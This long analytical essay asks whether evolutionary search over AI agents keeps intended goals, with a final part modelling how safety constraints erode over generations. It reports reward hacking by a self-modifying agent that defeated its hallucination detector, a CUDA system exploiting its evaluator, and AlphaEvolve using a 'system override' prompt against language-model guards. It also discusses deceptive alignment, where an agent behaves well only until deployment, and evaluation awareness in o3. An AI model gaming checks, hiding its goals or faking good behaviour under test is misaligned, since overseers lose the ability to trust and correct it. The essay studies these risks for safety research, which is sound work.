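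Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still replicated quickly in the main environment.

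Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then still benefit in the main environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage during normal life and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

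None of these organisms needed to understand the test or intend to deceive anyone. Ofria's rule deleted the fast replicators it detected, which left those that appeared slow when tested. A test that removes undesirable variants also selects for undesirable variants that pass it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues' side experiment on invented tool use provides the clearest case in a self-modifying agent. Their coding agents ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out what looked like a command and its result without running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. Sakana AI adds that these false logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated them as evidence that its code worked.

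The team used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, which seemed enough because an agent that invented tool use on one task was likely to do it on the others. For each task, an agent could earn one point for a log free of invented tool use. It could earn up to one more for using tools in all of its calls to the model, but only if it had earned the first point. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

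To detect invented tool use, the team had the program add special markers to its record whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The team told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without exploiting the score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make invented tool use easier to spot, then tried remedies such as deleting the false output. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second had replaced the markers the detector looked for with a different record format, so the agent would get full marks even if the model kept inventing tool use.

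Anyone who chose the winner by score would have chosen agent 114. Zhang and colleagues caught the problem because they could read the code changes that led to it. They also report that agents exploited the score more often when the checking code was visible, though they give no figures. Hiding the code seems to have helped but did not prevent this exploit.

It is unclear whether the model was trying to defeat the detector. The edit was described as a move to a structured format, which a programmer might make just to tidy the code, but it broke an explicit instruction. The reason made no difference to the search, because the edit raised the score either way. One run on three tasks is not enough to estimate a rate of exploitation. But if only 1 mutation in 10,000 could beat this detector, a run of 150 would have had about a 1.5% chance of finding one, so the loophole was probably much easier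 to find than that.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, three months before it presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. An evaluator checked that each kernel gave the right answer and measured its speed. Sakana AI reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code.

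Outside programmers soon found that some of these results were wrong. One kernel that had appeared about 150 times faster was in fact about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel could reuse a correct answer that an earlier calculation had left in memory, instead of computing its own. The company also reported other loopholes, strengthened the evaluator, and revised its claims.

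Speed and correctness are much easier to define than helpfulness or honesty, and experienced people wrote this evaluator. They still published the inflated results before anyone noticed the problem. A 150-fold speed-up should perhaps have aroused suspicion, but the search was meant to find large improvements.

### Mathematicians and their verifiers

Evolutionary search can miss the intended goal even in mathematics, which ought to be the best case for the first premise because the goal is often exact. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, one of the group, described AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding such exploits in *math discovery at scale* (2025).

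One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four others. Computers usually store distances approximately, so the first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners almost on top of one another, which made the differences too small for the verifier to detect. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which the true number must lie. When a measurement is uncertain, he would score the worst case. He says building a verifier that resists exploitation takes considerable human effort.

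Sometimes the score covered only part of what the mathematicians asked for. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, they told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that worked for square grids of every size, but they scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25, so selection depended only on those sizes. It found optimal tilings for them and performed inconsistently on the others.

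The most elaborate exploits arose when the evaluator contained language models. In one experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given it. Georgiev and colleagues had told this model never to reveal the function, but certain questions made it do so anyway, and the best programs competed to extract the formula fastest. The team then allowed only yes-or-no answers, which closed the loophole, but the model's answers were often wrong.

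In another experiment, programs questioned three guards about prizes behind three doors. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth about only one door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won the top prize of $110 every time. The cheap models playing the guards misinterpreted the questions, so this correct solution scored only $83 on average.

The search raised the average to $94 by simplifying the wording. The language model proposing the changes then wrote that it would "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later programs told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, and the average reached $110. The final program got a perfect score on a logic puzzle by making the guards stop playing their parts. The model had identified a weakness in the evaluator and aimed its mutations at it.

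### Are these faults of the score or of the search?

A defender of evolutionary search can reply that the score was at fault in each of these failures. The search found what the designers had asked for, and another powerful method would have found it too. Much of this is true. Kwa and colleagues' results cover training by reward as well as selection above a threshold, and their paper cites a program trained by reward that scored highly in a racing game without completing the course.

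Better scoring rules also produce better results. In the moving sofa problem, the task is to find the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor. Tao and his colleagues prevented the sofa from cutting through walls by counting only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36.

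People still had to make these scores reliable. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, gives mathematicians the task of designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by a reliable evaluator is strong evidence for a result, but that only some fields, such as algorithms, proofs and code, have such evaluators.

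The reply correctly explains what went wrong, but it does not save the first premise, because a faulty score makes that premise false. Designers also cannot judge whether a score is good enough without considering the search, because the search determines how much the score's errors matter. An evaluator that occasionally makes huge errors may be adequate for choosing among ten variants but useless for choosing among a million. In that sense, the search is partly responsible for the failure.

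The successful repairs are also hard to reconcile with fixing everything in advance. Sims, Ofria and the mathematicians all got good results by looking at what the search had produced and then changing the score or the test. Keeping the goal fixed while people revise the score seems sensible, but safety then depends on someone noticing each exploit in time. A falling tower is easy to notice, but the AI CUDA Engineer's own developers missed its exploit, and a capable agent's exploit might look like good work.

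Repeatedly correcting a score does not always make it match the goal. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the first results put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

An exact verifier can check the whole of a finished shape, such as a sofa, but it cannot check everything an agent might do after the test, which was the problem with controller E.

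## Whether selection for a goal produces agents that have that goal

Suppose the waste-paper team has a perfect way to score its robots. After each test, inspectors who never make a mistake about what belongs in the bin check the room, and a robot gains points only for doing the job better. The first premise of the fixed-goal argument is then true. The second premise, that the top scorer's internal goal matches the intended one, is still unsettled, because the inspectors score what a robot did in the test rooms without knowing why it did it.

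### Three agents with the same score

The team now evolves planning agents, which predict the results of possible actions and choose the one whose result best fits their internal goal. Such an agent wants something only in the sense that its planning aims at it. Three agents, P, Q and R, get full marks in all 200 test rooms.

P wants waste paper to end up in the bin, and Q wants bare floors. All the loose paper on the test-room floors is waste, so Q does exactly the same work as P. R wants to spend as much time as possible on its charging dock. It knows that the team will install one of the top scorers in an office for years and delete the other agents, so it collects paper perfectly until the installation.

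In the office, a draught blows a signed contract off a desk. P leaves it alone. Q recognises the contract but throws it away, because its goal is to clear everything off the floor. R is still on its dock, where it has been since Monday. Controller E would also have thrown the contract away, but only because it could not tell a contract from waste. A better recogniser would therefore correct E's behaviour but not change Q's.

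The team cannot tell from the score which kind of agent it has. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a top scorer has a given goal is proportional to the share of variants tried that had that goal, times the chance that a variant with that goal gets full marks. This chance is the same for all three agents, so it cancels out. If mutation produced ten agents like Q for every one like P, a top scorer is still ten times as likely to be like Q as like P.

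More varied tests would help against Q. If one room in 1,000 has a valuable paper on the floor, Q has an 82% chance of getting through 200 tests without meeting one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. More varied tests would not help against R, because it behaves like P in every room that it judges to be a test.

### Inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "inner alignment" to the problem of getting a system's internal goal to match the score. Outer alignment means getting the score to match the intended goal, which the perfect inspectors have solved. The paper calls a system a mesa-optimizer if a search process produced it and it also searches. A planner searches for ways to reach its goal, whereas a bottle cap keeps water in only because people designed it to.

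Evolutionary search over goal-directed agents involves two maximisations, one inside the other. The agent picks the behaviour that best serves its internal goal, and the outer search picks the agent whose behaviour scores highest. The internal goal affects the outer choice only through behaviour. In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the score depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. The delay is a clue that the points come from the lamp, but an evolutionary search that compares only total scores doesn't use it.

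Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think that the right goal has a less than even chance of being selected, even if the scores are equal. Some wrong goals take less work to pursue. Q can see at a glance whether a floor is bare, while P has to work out whether each sheet is waste, so Q can spend the time it saves on better planning. They make the same point about people. A child who wanted only to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain knows immediately that stubbing a toe is bad. If the perfect score rewards speed, which would be reasonable, Q could beat P in every test room.

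There are also many wrong goals, and some are probably simpler than the right one. If it takes 20 bits to describe the intended goal, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and if it takes 40 bits, there are about a trillion. Hubinger and colleagues therefore argue that ruling out every simpler goal gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. Their argument probably overstates the practical difficulty, because most of those descriptions would not lead a robot to collect any paper, and a single well-chosen test can rule out many of the others, though the team still has to think of that test.

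An agent's mistaken beliefs about the world can also hide a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that the dirt it picks up is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, then stops, though its goal has not changed. This is a problem for a search meant to make agents more capable, because a better understanding of the world can end the good behaviour that earned the score.

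None of this applies to a system without an internal goal, and a search need not produce a system that has one. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it will. Suppose a search has 1,000 units of effort to divide equally among the kinds of situation an agent will meet. It could spend them all on ready-made rules, or it could spend 500 on building a planner, which adds 10 units of its own effort in every situation, and divide the other 500 as before. With 10 kinds of situation, the rules are better, because each situation gets 100 units with rules alone and 60 with the planner. With 100 kinds, the planner is better, because each gets 10 units with rules alone and 15 with the planner. Varied tests therefore help to expose Q but also favour the sort of system that can have Q's problem. For agents built on language models, the question is less open, because developers already use these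 models to plan.

### Deceptive alignment

R is an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which an agent pursues the score only because this will later help it pursue something else. They illustrate it with an agent that makes five trips across a grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B. If it goes to B on either of the first two trips, the designers change its goal to A. After the second trip, they no longer change its goal. The agent therefore gets three visits to B if it goes to A twice first, but only one if it goes to B immediately.

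The agent might do better by choosing at random even if it could not tell which trip it was on. If it goes to B with probability p each time, it can expect 5p − 7p² + 3p³ visits. This is highest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56 (Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61), where it is about 1.13, slightly more than the one visit the agent gets by always going to B. Hiding the difference between testing and use therefore greatly reduces the reward for deception but does not quite remove it.

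Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment. The agent's goal must extend past the next correction, the agent must know that it is under selection and roughly for what, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. They mainly had in mind a single system that training repeatedly adjusts. An evolutionary search instead copies a variant or passes it over, without correcting it, so R's reason to behave well is to get itself installed or to get its offspring copied. An agent that cared only about dock time during the current test would have no such reason and would go straight to the dock. The third condition is easy to meet, because the team intends to stop the search and install a variant.

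The search also has to find such an agent. Q requires only tests in which bare floors and collected waste go together. P requires mutations capable of building the right goal, and either tests that penalise simpler goals or some luck. R requires a long-range goal, knowledge of the selection process and enough foresight to connect them. An agent that has R's goal but doesn't know it is under selection scores nothing, which makes R much harder to reach by small steps from a simple starting agent. R is easier to reach from an agent that already understands the scoring and plans far ahead, because a mutation could give that agent R's goal without lowering its score.

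R's deception may also put it at a disadvantage, because it has to keep checking whether the test is over, which takes computing time that P can devote to paper. If this reduced R's lineage's offspring by 1% in each generation, the lineage would shrink by 87% relative to P's over 200 generations. Evolution is good at acting on such small differences. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that on a complex task the extra computation could be tiny compared with what the task itself requires. A search that tests each variant on 60 tasks would have trouble detecting a difference that small.

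Language models have made the condition about knowledge easier to meet, because their training data includes a great deal about how developers test AI systems. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

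This does not demonstrate R, because a model might behave better under observation out of habit, without any long-range goal, and these models came from ordinary training rather than an evolutionary search. But it weakens the case for simply adding more tests. Evolution had already produced a response to test conditions in Ofria's digital organisms, which had no language or understanding, and an agent built on a language model can start with that ability.

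### Goals found by search

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution set the goals of simulated creatures directly. The creatures lived in a small world with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. An action network turned what the creature sensed into movement, and an evaluation network turned the same input into a number for how good the creature's situation was. During its life, a creature adjusted its action network to do more of whatever raised this number, while its evaluation network stayed as it was at birth. Creatures that did well reproduced and the others died, without any evaluator scoring them.

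Populations that could both evolve and learn were more successful than populations that could do only one. This is evidence for the second premise, or something close to it, because selection through births and deaths alone produced inherited goals good enough to guide learning. But the evaluation network could rate only what a creature sensed, such as nearby food. It could not represent leaving descendants, so no creature could inherit that as its goal.

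Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. In that run, inborn behaviour became so good that selection did not weed out faulty evaluation networks. A creature that avoids danger by instinct loses little if it also inherits a network that rates danger as good. When behaviour does not depend on an internal goal, good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that the goal is good.

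Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which internal reward a learning agent should have in order to do best by a fixed criterion of success. The obvious answer is the criterion itself. Their agents learned by trial and error over 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent earned a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

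Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards. The best one gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst in itself. All the other rewards that outperformed the best reward based on food alone also penalised thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and peaked when the two values differed by 0.04. When the penalty was too large, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough.

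In another experiment, agents had to open boxes to get food, which escaped unless they ate it on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best internal reward still favoured opening boxes. Agents with this reward spent half their lives opening empty boxes and could then feed themselves as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how. Singh and colleagues compare the early behaviour to play.

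The fitness criterion in these experiments was exactly what the designers wanted, but it still favoured agents with other goals because the agents were limited. A slow learner that is rewarded for drinking, for example, does not have to discover the benefits of drinking through a long chain of consequences. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, makes the general point that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals different from the designer's own. An agent with unlimited time to learn would not need this help, so the advantage of a different goal may shrink as agents become more capable.

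Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every combination on a list rather than by evolution, but a competent evolutionary search would tend towards the same ones because they score best. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used evolution to look for rewards. The mismatch is harmless on the grid, where drinking helps an agent to eat. If the designers moved the agent to a world where thirst no longer interfered with eating, its reward would still penalise thirst, so it would have a reason to keep going to the water.

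### The argument from human evolution

Writers on AI safety, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, often argue from human evolution. Natural selection favoured human traits according to how well they spread the genes behind them, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Selection continued for a very long time, and nobody could cheat the criterion. Yet humans want food, sex, friendship and status, and they use contraception. If selection for reproduction did not produce creatures that want to reproduce as much as possible, selection for any other goal may not produce agents that want that goal.

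Sperm donation shows more clearly than contraception that selection for genetic fitness did not make people care much about spreading their genes. A healthy man could have dozens or even hundreds of children through donation, with little effort or expense. This would greatly increase his genetic fitness, yet almost no men take the opportunity, even though they understand how it would spread their genes.

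Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison but call it an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They think it is also, to some extent, an existence proof. That seems about right, since one case can show that selection sometimes produces planners with other goals, but not how often.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 and 2023 that human evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution influenced people's values only indirectly, by shaping a genome that set up a brain with certain built-in rewards and ways of learning. Each person then acquired values over a lifetime. AI training, however, directly adjusts the network that people will use. Pope also objected to treating ancient and modern humans as one trained system in two environments. They are separate people who learned in different environments, so modern behaviour does not show that a trained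 mind drops its values when its surroundings change.

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, objected that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. Suppose a breeder prefers pale moths. The gene variant for paleness might leave 45 copies for each original, and the variant for darkness 32.5. Those numbers are fitnesses, but the breeder was selecting for paleness. In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. Factory soot made dark moths better camouflaged, and cleaner air later reversed this. In Sotala's view, evolution selected people for caring about many particular things, including sex, children and play, and they still care about them. An AI system selected steadily for one thing might keep that goal more reliably than humans kept any of theirs.

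### Which replies apply to evolutionary search

Pope was comparing evolution with gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in the direction that improves its results. For an evolutionary search, the strength of his reply depends on what offspring inherit. If the search mutates the weights of a network that does no further learning, selection acts on the finished agent, and Pope is right that the human case is a poor match. If offspring inherit a learning procedure, an internal reward or instructions for building up a memory, the system has the same two levels as human evolution. Ackley and Littman's creatures had both levels, and hyperagents partly do. For such systems, Pope's account of why humans ended up with their own values is a reason to expect that the agents will too.

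His point about separate people also applies to AI agents. An agent that keeps learning while it works in an office will become a somewhat different agent from the one the team tested. The original agent may therefore not have abandoned its goal, but the owner of the contract is still left with an agent that may not pursue it.

Sotala is right that a search with a constant score avoids one source of confusion in nature, and that selection can produce real concern for something. Evolution too could act only on what parents did, yet most parents who look after their children care about them. But if selection acts on particular traits, then any trait that gets the paper cleared in the test rooms will spread there, and wanting bare floors is such a trait. His reply describes well how Q arises. It would support the second premise only if designers could select for caring about the goal itself,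 as the breeder could select for paleness by looking at the moths.

Sotala accepts a weaker version of the evolutionary argument, in which an agent selected to pursue a goal in one setting may stop serving it if the setting changes enough. He disputes that humans show the change is likely to be drastic. This unresolved disagreement affects how much damage to expect. It matters less for the second premise, which requires the goals to match and already fails in the case of Q.

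A better reason to doubt the human comparison is that early humans had no concept of a gene. Evolution could hardly have made them want to spread something they could not represent, and, as Hubinger and colleagues note, nothing in their experience would have let them work out the concept. An agent built on a language model starts with concepts of waste paper, contracts and what its designers probably want, so a search might need only a small change to direct its planning toward the right one. This makes P easier to reach than the human case suggests, but it also makes R easier to reach, because an agent can use the same understanding of its designers to pass their tests.

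## How goals change over many generations

Suppose the waste-paper team gets lucky and its search produces P, the agent that wants waste paper to end up in the bin. The team wants a faster robot, so it continues the search with P as the first parent. The third premise of the fixed-goal argument is that whatever carries P's goal will survive the mutation and selection that follow. Population geneticists study whether genes survive these same processes, and much of their mathematics applies to anything that is copied with errors and selected.

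### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits the change in the average of any trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Let z be how closely a variant's internal goal matches the intended one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Let w be the number of offspring the variant leaves, which depends on its score. The equation is

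w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

A bar means an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average match from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between number of offspring and match. It is positive if variants with better-matched goals tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated. In the last term, E(w Δz), Δz is the difference between a parent's match and the average match of its offspring. The term averages this difference over all parents, weighted by their number of offspring. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) applies the equation to digital organisms and treats this term as the effect of mutation, as this section does.

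The equation follows from counting offspring. The offspring's average match is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(w Δz), where the first two terms are the covariance of w and z.

For example, suppose that in a population of 100 agents, 90 have the intended goal (z = 1) and leave one offspring each, while the other ten have an unrelated goal (z = 0) and leave 1.5 each on average. The average number of offspring, w̄, is then 1.05, the average match with the intended goal, z̄, is 0.90, and the covariance of w and z is −0.045. If mutation destroys the goal in 1% of the offspring of the 90, the mutation term is −0.009. The two terms add up to −0.054, and dividing by w̄ gives a change in z̄ of −0.051. The average match therefore falls from 0.90 to about 0.85 in one generation, and selection causes five-sixths of the fall.

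The first two premises affect the covariance, which is zero when P and Q, the agent that wants bare floors, get the same score, and negative when Q works faster and the score rewards speed. The mutation term will usually be negative for a goal that started out right, because mutation can't improve a perfect match. The third premise therefore holds only if the covariance is large enough to offset the loss from mutation.

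Steven Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that a parent with few offspring contributes little to the mutation term. Defenders of evolutionary search make the same point when they argue that badly damaged variants die out. The dangerous mutations are those that damage the goal but leave the agent competent.

The equation is true of any population, but it is not enough to predict change over many generations. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the equation tracks only averages, while what happens in the next generation depends on the full distribution of the trait. Predicting that requires further assumptions about mutation and selection.

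### A constraint that 1% of mutations break

Suppose P has a safety constraint that makes it ask a person before throwing away a sheet with handwriting on it. In each variant, the constraint either works or does not. Every offspring receives one mutation, 1% of mutations break the constraint, and none repairs it. The population is large enough for chance to average out. What happens to the constraint over many generations depends on how it affects the score.

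If the test rooms contain no handwriting, the constraint has no effect on the score, so the covariance is zero and nothing offsets the mutation term. After 100 generations, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of lineages still have the constraint. Half have lost it by generation 69, and fewer than 1% have it after 500 generations.

A generation here is one modification in a line of descent, and a search can test many variants without making any lineage very long. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment was only two modifications from the starting agent. After ten modifications, 90% of lineages would still have the constraint. Short experiments may therefore show few lineages losing the constraint, even if almost all would lose it in a longer search.

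Now suppose the rooms contain handwritten scrap. Asking about it takes time, so agents without the constraint work faster and leave 5% more offspring. If they start as 1 in 1,000 agents, their ratio to agents with the constraint starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. With a constant advantage and no new mutations, the two groups are equal in size after about 142 generations, since ln(999)/ln(1.05) is 141.6. If mutation also keeps breaking the constraint at the 1% rate, this takes only about 33 generations.

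In the case most favourable to the premise, the rooms contain some valuable handwritten sheets. Agents lose points for destroying them, so agents without the constraint leave 5% fewer offspring. Selection keeps removing these agents, but mutation keeps producing more, because 1% of the offspring of agents with the constraint lack it. Suppose an agent with the constraint leaves one offspring on average, and a share q of the population lacks the constraint. The population average is then 1 − 0.05q offspring, and each agent with the constraint leaves 0.99 offspring that also have it. The share stays constant when these two numbers are equal, which gives q = 20%. In general, q is the mutation rate divided by the reduction in offspring, here 1% divided by 5%. Even if losing the constraint were fatal, 1% of each new generation would lack it.

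The table shows the share of agents that lack the constraint, assuming every agent starts with it and the mutation rate stays at 1%.

| Generation | Constraint has no effect on score | Agents without it leave 5% more offspring | Agents without it leave 5% fewer offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 75% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 20% |
| 500 | 99% | nearly 100% | 20% |

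The columns look similar for the first ten generations. An inspector who checked a few dozen agents at that point could not tell whether the search would keep its constraint.

The 20% figure describes the whole population, but the team installs only one agent. If agents without the constraint score lower, picking the top scorer should reduce the risk of installing one of them below 20%. The size of the reduction depends on how accurate the tests are. The score of an agent that solves half its tasks on average will vary by about 6.5 percentage points from one set of 60 tasks to another, which can easily hide a small difference between agents with and without the constraint.

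A small difference in score can also lead to a large difference in number of offspring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves 45% of its tasks is about 24% less likely to be chosen as a parent than one that solves 50% and has the same number of children. With a penalty of 24% instead of 5%, only about 4% of agents would lack the constraint at equilibrium. So if the designers can make the constraint affect the score and measure it well, selection can preserve it fairly effectively.

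### Chance in small populations

A search over expensive agents may keep only ten or twenty at a time, so chance has a large effect on which lineages survive. Suppose a population has ten agents that all leave the same number of offspring on average. By chance, some will leave none and others will leave several. Eventually the whole population will descend from one of the original ten, which biologists call fixation. If one of the ten lacks the constraint, its lineage has a 10% chance of taking over, even though it has no advantage.

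The 37% is therefore an average over very different outcomes. In a small population, often either nearly all the agents have the constraint or nearly all lack it. If the constraint survives one run, that is only weak evidence that it will survive the next.

A penalty gives less protection in a small population. A standard approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that one agent's lineage takes over a population of N as (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)), where s is its advantage in offspring. An agent with a 5% disadvantage has about a 6% chance in a population of ten, not much below the 10% chance for an agent with no disadvantage. In a population of 100, its chance is about 1 in 200,000.

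Chance can also remove agents that selection favours. A single agent with a 5% advantage has about a 10% chance of taking over a large population, because its lineage will probably die out while rare. The 142-generation calculation leaves out this risk because it starts with an established minority. But if 1% of mutations break the constraint, a large population produces many agents that break it in every generation, and one of their lineages will soon become established.

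Strict selection reduces the effective population size. When the waste-paper search kept only its two best scorers, all the other traits of those two controllers spread along with the traits that had earned their scores. An archive gives some protection because the designers can restart from an ancestor that still has the constraint, but only if they notice that later generations have lost it.

### The error threshold

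With a 5% penalty for lacking the constraint, doubling the mutation rate from 1% to 2% doubles the share of agents without it to 40%. At a rate of 4%, the share is 80%. At 5%, no agent keeps the constraint in the long run, because an agent with it leaves an average of 0.95 offspring that also have it, the same as the total left by an agent without it.

This is a simple case of the error threshold, an idea from the chemist Manfred Eigen's work on self-replicating molecules in the 1970s. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, describe it as a maximum mutation rate beyond which a population loses its genetic information. In their simplified model, the loss begins when copying errors cancel out the original type's selective advantage over its mutants.

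The threshold makes complicated goals harder to preserve than simple ones. Suppose losing the constraint lowers an agent's score by 5%, the constraint depends on several parts of the program, and each mutation has a 0.1% chance of breaking any given part. With 10 parts, about 1% of mutations break the constraint, and 80% of agents still have it at equilibrium. With 52 parts, slightly more than 5% of mutations break it, so the same penalty is no longer enough and the population eventually loses the constraint completely.

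Different abilities have different thresholds, because losing them lowers the score by different amounts. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code, a far higher rate of damage than in any of these examples. The search still preserved code editing, because an agent that lost it could not enter the archive. This rule would not have protected a constraint that had little effect on the score. A search can therefore lose a safety constraint while its best score keeps rising, and the designers would see nothing unusual in the scores.

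### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent, a variant's long-run success depends on how well its offspring cope with mutation as well as on its own score. Suppose variant P has a complicated goal, and 10% of its offspring are too damaged to work. Variant Q has a simpler goal, and only 2% of its offspring fail. P scores higher on the tests and leaves 1.05 offspring for every one that Q leaves, but that amounts to 0.945 working offspring for P and 0.98 for Q. If the two lineages started out equal in number, Q's would outnumber P's by ten to one in a little over 60 generations. If mutations were ten times rarer, P would leave about 1.04 working offspring to Q's 0.998, and P's lineage would outgrow Q's.

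Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as height in a landscape where neighbouring points are designs one mutation apart. In Caltech's description of an experiment by Claus Wilke, Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and two colleagues, a fast replicator may sit on a high, narrow peak. Its mutated offspring tend to fall off. On a lower but flatter peak, most offspring do nearly as well as their parents.

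Wilke and colleagues tested this in 2001 with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then had the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower organism won once the mutation rate was high enough.

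Wilke and Adami (2003) noted that a population's average fitness can rise while its individual replication rates fall, if the population becomes sufficiently robust to mutation. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), networks evolving under high mutation rates also became more robust to mutation. The share of mutations that were lethal fell, and the share with little or no effect rose.

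Robustness could help preserve a goal. If P checked for handwriting in three separate places, a mutation that broke one check would leave two. But selection favours robustness only in traits that affect the score. If asking about handwriting doesn't affect the score, agents with three checks have no advantage over agents with one, and mutation will slowly remove the extra checks. The simpler goal may also be the more robust one. When it is, as in the example of P and Q, heavy mutation favours wrong goals that are simple and hard to break.

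### Muir's laying hens

The handwriting constraint was lost either because mutation broke it and selection did not remove the mutation, or because breaking it saved time. A trait can also change because it is correlated with something that the score rewards. The covariance in Price's equation measures only the association between a trait and success, so it can be large even if the trait does not contribute to success.

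Some breeders tested hens in individual cages so they could count each bird's eggs, although farms kept hens in groups. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a comparison between a commercial line selected this way and a control line, bred at random from a sample of the same stock taken 20 years earlier. In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid more eggs than the controls. In 12-bird cages, 89% of the commercial hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the controls. The researchers did not trim the birds' beaks or dim the lights to limit pecking and cannibalism.

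Muir and colleagues conclude that selecting hens individually made them worse at living together. The numbers fit this conclusion, although with only one commercial line, chance may have contributed. Egg output in a single cage accurately measured what each hen could lay alone, but it contained no information about what she would do to her neighbours.

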